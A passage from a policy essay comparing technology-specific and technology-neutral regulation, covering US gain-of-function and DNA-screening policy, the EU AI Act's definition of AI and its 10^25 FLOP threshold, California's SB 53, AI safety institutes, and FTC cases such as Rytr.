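The government used a shorter list for research that people might misuse. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The policy that followed in 2012 applied to a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and was reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment.

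The seven effects did not need supplementing, because they describe what an experiment does, but the list of 15 agents did. The list included bird flu, Ebola and anthrax but no coronavirus, so the policy did not cover work that made a SARS-like virus more transmissible. The government had to deal with that work through a funding pause in 2014 and another policy in 2017. By early 2023, its own biosecurity advisers were recommending that it look beyond the list.

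A replacement with a much longer list came out in May 2024 but never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts that the replacement was due to start on 6 May 2025 and that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the new text took more than 14 months.

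The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of scientific societies, describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy drops the list but keeps the seven effects, with small changes. It now applies to any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or materials. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the effects and could have serious consequences for society. Work that only might do so needs a recommendation from a single federal review body before it can receive funds.

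The fix was adopted about three and a half years after the advisers' report of early 2023. The government had a usable replacement little more than a year after the report, but withdrew it the day before it was due to take effect. The withdrawal was a political decision that no choice of trigger would have prevented.

As Reed and Koops would expect, the broad wording has drawn complaints. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague terms will complicate the rules. Under the 2012 policy a researcher could check a list of 15 names, but now she must judge whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and whether it could harm society as severely as, for example, a surge of patients that impairs the health system. If she fails to recognise and report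 dangerous work, she and her institution may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Some laboratories will probably avoid borderline projects, including useful ones on vaccines. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

The policy is only partly in operation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write it into their grants and contracts, and meanwhile the 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research continues. The select agent rules also remain in force.

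The ban mostly does not cover research done purely on computers. A scientist may use software to design a new organism, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will instead monitor what AI makes possible in biology. Drawing the line at plans to make the organism may be sensible, since computer models of disease are widely used in medicine and the physical experiment is the step that can infect someone. But it leaves the government dependent on checks at the point where a design is made into a molecule.

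### Screening by sequence and by function

Companies that make DNA to order are one such checkpoint. Many have long voluntarily checked orders against the sequences of known dangerous organisms. On 5 November 2026 the United States made screening a requirement by obliging federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that suppliers must verify who their customers are and screen what they order, and that the requirements will phase in over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

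Comparing sequences with known ones is another way of checking against a list and has the same weakness. AI design tools make such checks less effective. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the nonprofit NTI, describes one response. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, so that a supplier could recognise where a design came from. The watermark would help only with tools whose makers adopt it.

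The more ambitious proposal is to screen for function, asking what a sequence would do instead of what it resembles. This is like regulating a named harm instead of a named technique. In principle it should stay useful much longer as the technology changes, but it is much harder to carry out. In 2010 a US National Research Council committee concluded that, for the foreseeable future, regulators could not define select agents by predicting dangerous properties from sequence. Prediction has improved enormously since, but several difficulties would remain even with better software. A gene's effect depends on the organism and the genes around it. Most genes in a dangerous microbe do ordinary work that harmless relatives also need, so a careless functional test would block many legitimate orders. Confirming a prediction may require an experiment too dangerous to perform. Suppliers also have to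 decide on each order within days, at a price customers will pay.

A supplier can use both, with the list for quick decisions and functional prediction for orders that the list can't settle. The chemical weapons treaty similarly combines a ban based on purpose with inspections based on schedules of chemicals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends that US rules build on the capability-based benchmarks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing. Such rules could require a screening system to detect certain hazards but let the supplier choose the method, so the method could improve without a new policy.

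Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted by 王, raises a different objection: the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when scientists can alter organisms in many other ways. She considers screening necessary but only one of several tools, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Critics made the same complaint about the 1976 guidelines. A checkpoint on one technique can still be worth having, as long as nobody assumes that it controls the hazard.

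### Faults of the trigger and faults of power

We can separate the two kinds of fault by asking which US laboratory rules a company with no federal funding must obey.

| Rules | What brings work under them | Do they bind this company? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA | No |
| Draft NIH biohazards policy | Materials that may harm human health | No |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Seven dangerous effects | No |
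| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Buying synthetic DNA, RNA or the machines that make them | No |
| Select agent rules | Possession of a listed agent or toxin | Yes |

The company may ignore all the texts in the first four rows, regardless of their trigger. Two name a technology and two name mainly harms. The only rules it must obey use a list of names, the trigger that has otherwise worked least well over time. Those rules are binding because Congress put them in a statute with criminal penalties.

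Poorly chosen regulatory triggers explain the missing natural pathogens, the coronaviruses absent from the 2012 list, the herbicide-tolerant grass and the EU's treatment of the edited lettuce. In each case the institution had real power over some work, but the text applied that power to the wrong work. Weak powers explain why private laboratories stay outside most US biosafety policy. They are also the concern in Endy's complaint that the screening policy gives NIST a great deal to do quickly without matching funds. Neither problem explains the fate of the 2020 crop rule, since the court objected to the agency's reasoning.

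Agencies have repaired the triggers in their rules far more often than their legal powers, because they can change the triggers on their own. NIH can rewrite the conditions of its own grants, and has done so for synthetic DNA, for gene drives and now, in draft, for all biohazards. It can't extend those conditions to people who don't want its money. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote to the July policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research will need "additional statutory action". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the same gap in DNA screening with legislative text that already exists.

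The screening policy may lead suppliers to screen some orders it doesn't legally cover. A supplier that wants federally funded customers has to build a screening system, and may find it easier to run every order through it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who regrets that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, hopes suppliers will do this, and Hopkins thinks that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. But the policy gives suppliers no reason to screen if they don't care about these customers, and a better definition of dangerous DNA would not change that.

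## Whether a mandate can name AI and keep up: the EU AI Act and compute thresholds

ChatGPT appeared 19 months into the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, so legislators had less time to study their subject than NIH had with recombinant DNA. Biologists had used that technique for three years when NIH first wrote rules for it. The EU's legislators had to define AI, decide how to treat a kind of model their draft had ignored, and choose who could correct the text later. Some parts of the Act have kept up with AI much better than others.

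### From a list of techniques to a general definition

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined AI as software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The annex had three entries: machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation. The proposal would have let the Commission update the annex by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

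This resembled the chemical weapons treaty's schedules. But a nerve agent missing from the schedules is still a banned weapon, while software that used a technique missing from the annex would have fallen outside the AI Act.

Governments worried more about what the annex included. In comments from October 2021, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark objected that the definition covered common statistical systems that had existed for decades. A bank's credit-scoring formula from the 1980s would have counted as AI. Denmark wanted to limit the term to systems with some autonomy and exclude software that merely applies codified rules. It was also sceptical of defining AI in an annex that the Commission could update.

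The legislators dropped the annex. The final definition, in Article 3(1), covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Its objectives may be "explicit or implicit". That phrase replaced "human-defined objectives", which also appears in the FRONTIER Act's July text, borrowed from a 2020 US statute. The new phrase works better now because the EU definition can cover an AI agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it.

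*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) calls the definition future-proof and, "quite surprisingly", technology neutral, because it covers both language models and older programs that follow symbolic rules. The definition is still specific to AI, so it is neutral only among AI techniques.

The lower boundary of the definition is less clear because it depends heavily on the word "infers". In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that exclude, for example, a program that forecasts a price from its historical average. The guidelines don't bind courts, which may draw the line elsewhere. But no important kind of AI model has yet fallen outside the definition, and legislators didn't change it when they amended the Act in July 2026.

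### A law about uses and a model with no particular use

A more serious fault of the 2021 proposal was that its main duties depended on the purpose that a system's provider intended. Software for sorting job applications, for example, counted as high-risk because employment was on the Act's list of sensitive areas. A company selling it would have had to check its data, document the design and arrange human oversight before selling.

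A company that sold a model able to sort applications, write poems and correct code had almost no obligations, because it had not intended the model for any particular use. If a customer turned the model into a hiring tool, the customer became the provider of a high-risk system and was responsible for training data it had never seen.

Governments noticed this a year before ChatGPT. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an article on general-purpose systems, but the article said only that selling one did not by itself bring it under the law. The governments reversed that position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models" in June 2023. By that autumn Spain, which chaired the governments' negotiations, was working on a two-tier scheme, with light duties for all such models and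 heavier ones for the most capable.

France, Germany and Italy resisted. Two foundation model companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments' opposition had put the entire law at risk, and an unnamed parliament official called their paper "a declaration of war".

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) maintained that the law regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". It never used the word "neutral", but The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* described the objection as a complaint that rules for foundation models would contradict a technology-neutral approach.

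The three governments' alternative was also technology-specific. It would have required every developer of a foundation model to publish a "model card" with details such as the model's number of parameters, its limits and the results of security tests. Developers would have followed codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. The governments objected less to naming the technology than to giving anyone much power over it. Their worry about "un-tested norms" was reasonable, since in 2023 nobody had experience of regulating these models.

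The compromise of December 2023 included codes of practice but kept the two tiers and backed them with fines. All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give information to companies that build products on the models, which eases the problem of the hiring tool. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties to test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

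The correction took about 30 months from the Council's text of November 2021 to the Act's adoption in June 2024, or 18 months if counted from ChatGPT's release. The new duties began in August 2025. Both figures understate how long it would have taken to correct an Act already in force, because the EU's legislators were still correcting a draft. With the Act in force, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and start the procedure again.

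### Testing the case for departing from neutrality

*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025), published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, examines nine policy documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the Act itself and texts from EU institutions, industry and civil society. It looks at how each group used the two ideas, then assesses how open the Act's scope is, how well the Act can anticipate risks and how durable its enforcement is.

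Industry tended to use "neutrality" to mean freedom to innovate, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting people. Ojanen concludes that the Act's departures from neutrality, especially its rules for general-purpose models, widened its scope and made it more future-proof.

The conclusion is right about scope. The 2021 draft placed almost no duties on a developer whose model had no particular purpose, while the final law places real ones. The draft's trigger depended on what people used a system for, which is close to what supporters of neutral mandates recommend, and it became inadequate before the law passed.

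A different technology-neutral clause could have fixed part of the problem, however. Legislators could have required anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system, such as a language model, a database or a camera, to give the buyer the information needed to comply. That duty would not address a model that is dangerous before anyone builds a product with it, so Ojanen's finding is strongest for the duties on systemic risk.

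The study also treats the general-purpose rules and the compute threshold as similar departures, although they have opposite effects. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and this functional definition widened the law. The threshold, a technical measurement, limits the heavier duties to some of those models.

A study of nine documents also cannot establish whether a law keeps up with technology. This one was published by the end of July 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models applied. Ojanen acknowledges that the Act's resilience is only potential until authorities enforce the Act, and warns that deregulatory politics may be the greatest danger to that resilience.

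One of the nine documents shows how the meaning of "neutrality" can shift. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the Act violated neutrality by covering more than machine learning. Ojanen replies that a law confined to machine learning would have to discriminate between AI techniques. The think tank meant equal treatment of AI and other technologies, while Ojanen's reply concerns equal treatment of different AI techniques.

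### What 10^25 measures

The compute threshold is less rigid than its critics often suggest. The European Commission's *Article 51* says a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

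Compute has one great attraction for a regulator, which is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. The usual formula is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

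Two models from 2024 show how the formula works. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

| Model | Calculation | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
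|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes, by a factor of 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No, about a third of it |

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. The presumption of systemic risk therefore applies only to the weaker model. The compute formula leaves out some operations and later training, but DeepSeek-V3's actual compute would have to be three times the estimate to reach the threshold.

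Two developments have since weakened the measure further. First, developers now improve models by letting them reason at length before answering. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as it would by answering directly. None of this counts as training compute, although the extra training that teaches a model to reason does.

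Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. Under the Act's recitals, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate that training data, but not the compute used to train the large model. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models to reason using about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, R1 would have generated 4 billion tokens. At two operations per token for each of R1's 37 billion active parameters, this would have taken about 3 × 10^20 operations, about one thirty-thousandth of the threshold. A small model can therefore gain much of a large model's skill while adding almost nothing to its own total.

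Legislators could try to set a separate threshold for distilled models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would exclude most cheap distillation, but a lower one would cover university projects.

The threshold covers more models every year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first above it. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, and there were probably more, since many developers keep their training compute secret. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. By then, companies will be filing safety paperwork for models far behind the frontier, while some more capable models stay below the threshold.

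### Which way to move the number

France returned to the subject in January 2025, when, according to MLex, it asked the Commission to review the threshold urgently and update it before the duties for model providers began that August. The request was part of France's wish list for simplifying EU law. Eighteen months later, the threshold in the official text was still 10^25.

The Commission may have been right to hesitate, because the Act doesn't make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. But more efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more developers can train ordinary models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

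This reflects a disagreement about what the threshold is for. The European Commission describes systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with equivalent impact. On that view, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 won't become harmless by 2028 just because its competitors have improved. A regulator concerned with absolute danger would keep the threshold where it is or lower it.

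The threshold works better as a filter for choosing which models the Commission examines first than as a measure of danger. The Act's wording supports this use, because capability is the legal test and compute only raises a presumption. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* recommends that legislators use technical proxies sparingly and only after considering the alternatives. A filter fits that advice fairly well if evaluators can overrule it and sometimes do. A developer whose model falls just below the threshold has little reason to volunteer it for examination, so the Commission needs to look for such models itself.

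### Who can change which part

The final EU AI Act does not let the Commission update the definition of AI by delegated act. Ojanen writes that it can, but that was true of the annex in the 2021 proposal. *Article 97* of the Act lists everything the Commission can change alone, and *Article 112* sets out the duties to review the rest.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | When somebody must review it |
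|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Parliament and governments, by a new law | In the general review, by August 2029 |
| Banned practices | Parliament and governments, by a new law | Every year |
| Broad areas of high-risk use, such as employment | Parliament and governments, by a new law | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Particular high-risk uses within those areas | Commission | Every year |
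| Compute threshold | Commission | No fixed date; it must act when the state of the art requires |
| Criteria for designating a model individually | Commission | No fixed date |

Parliament and the governments each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can add another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. These powers partly answer Ohm's worry about unelected officials extending a law, although a right to object is weaker than a required vote.

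The arrangement puts the number most likely to go out of date in the text that is easiest to change. So far, though, the Commission has not changed the threshold, while legislators have rewritten parts of the statute. They signed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The original Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption. A deadline helped speed up the amendments, which came into force six days before the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August.

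The Omnibus added two bans, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and on those that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on intimate images covers apps designed for the purpose, and it also stops a company from selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company has no adequate safeguards. A law against the harm alone would struggle to impose this kind of duty on a toolmaker. The ban does not cover somebody who makes the same picture by hand in an image editor, though other laws may apply.

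New technology can't fully explain that gap. DeepNude, an early app for "undressing" photographs of women, appeared in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The drafters left the practice off their list, and legislators added it after it had spread so widely that the omission was hard to defend.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" of a product, because legislators acknowledged that the old one risked covering too much. AI that serves as a safety component can count as high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety function must be intended to prevent or reduce danger, so software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as performing one. Such software may still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

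The Omnibus also brings back a list of AI techniques, but in a lesser role. It creates codes for types of AI and their underlying technologies, to show which testing bodies are competent to assess which systems. The Commission can update the codes on its own. If it leaves out a technique, a company using that technique may have trouble finding an approved tester, but the Act still covers its product.

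### The delayed half of the Act

The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems, the largest part of the Act. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they will begin in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The legislators said the delay was due to late technical standards and national authorities that had not yet been set up.

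The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

The postponed duties are the Act's most technology-neutral ones. They require results, such as accuracy and effective human oversight, and leave the methods to standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Ojanen objects that this lets industry settle questions about people's rights with little democratic control. The delay also raises a practical objection, since companies could not easily comply with general duties until someone had turned them into standards, which the Commission had requested in May 2023.

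By contrast, the rules that name general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule in August 2025, though providers had two more years to comply for models already on sale. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

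The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, further powers over products. With some exceptions for specialised sectors, it alone now supervises AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The legislators asked for the office to have enough permanent expert staff. It had about 125 people in 2025, not all of whom worked on enforcement.

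Administration explains more of the difference than the choice between specific and neutral wording does, because rules about a few model developers are easier to put into operation. A few dozen companies develop most of the models concerned, and one office in Brussels supervises them. The office brought nearly a thousand participants together to draft a code of practice, which was ready in July 2025. The high-risk rules apply to a great many companies and depend on authorities in 27 countries.

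Another amendment in the Omnibus moves in the direction that supporters of neutral mandates favour. It takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act and requires the Commission to write matching safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Factory equipment will then have one main set of rules, in a law that is defined by product and covers AI among other subjects.

### California's yearly review

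California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a threshold ten times as high, covering developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

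Those large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. By the estimates above, neither Llama 3.1 405B nor DeepSeek-V3 would qualify as a frontier model.

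Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness, but it matters less because the law mostly requires disclosure. A developer the law doesn't cover is excused from publishing documents rather than from a test its model might fail.

SB 53 gives no agency the Commission's power to change the threshold. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking account of scientific and technical developments and of national and international standards. It then recommends changes to the legislature, and only the legislature can make them.

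| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Effect of passing it | Presumption of systemic risk | Developer comes under the law |
| Size of developer | Irrelevant to the presumption | $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties |
| Covering a model below the threshold | Commission can designate it | No such power |
| Changing the threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Legislature |
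| Review of the threshold | No fixed date | Every year |

California's approach is closer to what Ohm wants, since elected members must vote on every change. It also makes neglect visible, because the legislature will have received an official report on what needs changing. The EU's approach is faster in principle but lets the Commission put off a decision without explaining why. A better design would combine the two by letting an agency change the threshold and requiring it to explain publicly each year why it has or hasn't. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and a threshold without a review date is especially prone to both problems.

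### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating companies according to features such as how much they spend on AI research, instead of measuring models at all. The paper argues that many of the risks come from how a company behaves. Weak security, poor supervision of internal AI agents and badly run tests can affect every model a company owns, including those it never releases.

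This avoids most of the problems with the formula. A company can't escape coverage by distilling a model or moving computation from training to use, because its total spending stays high. It also exempts a university that trains one large model but has no product.

However, the companies a financial test covers depend on what it measures. A revenue test would miss Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at about $32 billion in 2025 although it had nothing on sale. A spending test would probably cover it. Neither test would cover a small team that downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards. A spending test could also cover a large bank that buys a lot of computing for harmless purposes, unless the law limited the test to spending on AI, which would again require a definition of AI.

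California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which makes it narrower than a law using either alone. It doesn't cover a rich company that has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it spares a company that has such a model but little revenue from the heaviest duties. Legislators who worry more about gaps than overbreadth could apply those duties to companies that meet either threshold.

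### Whether the name brings lasting support

The American record casts doubt on Wheeler's hope that putting AI at the centre of an agency's remit would keep the agency's attention on it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no known model had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

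President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for regular reports but never finished them. A month after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, and Epoch AI estimated that its training took several times 10^26 operations. The revocation therefore removed the threshold when AI development had hardly begun to test it.

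The AI safety institutes have lasted longer, though their names and work have changed. Britain announced a £100 million taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its budget held up, at about £66 million a year in 2025, when it had more than 100 technical staff.

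The US AI Safety Institute started with much less, up to $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's job still includes voluntary testing of models for cyber and biological risks, but it now also includes assessing foreign AI systems and helping to resist foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

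Both governments dropped "safety" from the name but kept "AI", and they continued much of the technical testing. Support for work on AI therefore seems to have lasted longer than support for any particular view of its dangers. Funding and staffing differed far more between the two countries than the wording did, which fits the sceptics' view that politics matters more than drafting.

Neither body has its own statute. CAISI is part of NIST, whose general authority over measurement and standards is more than a century old and doesn't depend on AI. Under that authority, one administration set up an AI institute and the next changed its name and priorities, both without waiting for Congress.

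## Whether general regulators act on AI: the FTC, Ofcom and the FDA

NIST can measure and test AI models under its general authority, but it can't order anyone to change a product. People who say that existing law already covers AI, as ICLE does, have stronger agencies in mind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the British communications regulator Ofcom and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can all give companies orders, and none of them works mainly under an AI law. If existing law does cover AI, these agencies should have been able to deal with AI harms without new legislation.

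### One clause, two FTC policies

Congress added the ban on unfair and deceptive practices to Section 5 of the FTC's statute in 1938. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

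The clause has covered AI without difficulty when a company harmed or misled its own customers. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. In September 2024 the agency announced cases against five companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of case, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. All five commissioners, Democrats and Republicans, supported these four cases.

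The commissioners divided over the fifth company, Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with an option for generating customer reviews. According to Hogan Lovells, the complaint alleged that the tool produced "genuine-sounding" reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive other people, and of unfairly selling a tool that wrote reviews without regard to accuracy. It didn't accuse Rytr of deceiving the subscribers themselves. Rytr settled, and an order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

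Ferguson became chair the following month. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission dropped the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, which was its first action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy. Broadband Breakfast reported that the five-seat commission had two members by then, both Republicans.

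Ferguson and his colleague Mark Meador gave legal reasons as well as political ones. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they list three situations in which a supplier can be liable for deception by its customers:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

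They found that Rytr fitted none of these. An honest customer might want a first draft of a review to edit, and the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of any false review that a subscriber had published. They also found no evidence of injury to consumers. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, they added that under the 2024 commission's theory, the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would also be breaking the law.

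The comparison with pencils is weak, because the 2024 order banned only services dedicated to reviews or advertised for writing them, and Rytr could still sell the rest of its writing assistant. The point about evidence is better, because the agency had to connect the reviews to somebody's loss, even though it's hard to think of an innocent reason for one subscriber to generate tens of thousands of them. No court weighed these arguments, since Rytr consented to the order and later to its removal.

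The Rytr case is close to the test that people who doubt the importance of statutory drafting would want. The statute, the company and the complaint were the same in both years, but the result was the opposite because different people were in charge, though Section 5's breadth did allow both readings. The two commissions disagreed less than the case suggests, since both treated false claims about AI as illegal. In April 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests on general writing found it 53% accurate.

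They disagreed about the liability of toolmakers, which matters for cloned-voice fraud. In February 2024 the FTC proposed a rule against impersonating individuals and asked whether the rule should also cover companies that supply the tools while knowing, or having reason to know, about the fraud. The FTC hadn't adopted the rule when its leadership changed. Under Ferguson's reading of Section 5, a company that sells cloning software with legitimate uses faces little risk of FTC action unless it has reason to know what a customer is doing with it.

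### Companion chatbots and the FTC's new tasks

The commission that gave up the Rytr order was active on AI in other ways. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from users' attention, and how they enforce age limits. The FTC can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A study can lead to cases, but it doesn't oblige a company to change its chatbot.

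In 2026 the FTC also began enforcing the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. Since May 2026, the Act has required online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown did not consent to its publication. It expressly covers AI-generated forgeries, which avoids disputes over whether they count. Congress evidently thought Section 5 was not enough. But the removal duty applies mainly to services where users share content, and only after someone has posted the image.

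The president's executive order of December 2025 sought a very different use of Section 5. It told the FTC to explain when the section's ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that requires a model to change a true answer is forcing its developer to deceive people. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November 2026. If courts accepted the theory, a consumer protection clause would protect AI companies from state regulators, an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

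Section 5's repair time is hard to measure because its text hasn't changed and the two commissions disagree about whether it has a fault. If Ferguson is right, the statute has had a publicly known gap in its coverage of toolmakers for almost a year. The FTC's powers have a clearer fault. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency could not recover money for victims through its usual route in the courts, and Congress had not restored that power more than four years later.

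### What the Online Safety Act leaves out

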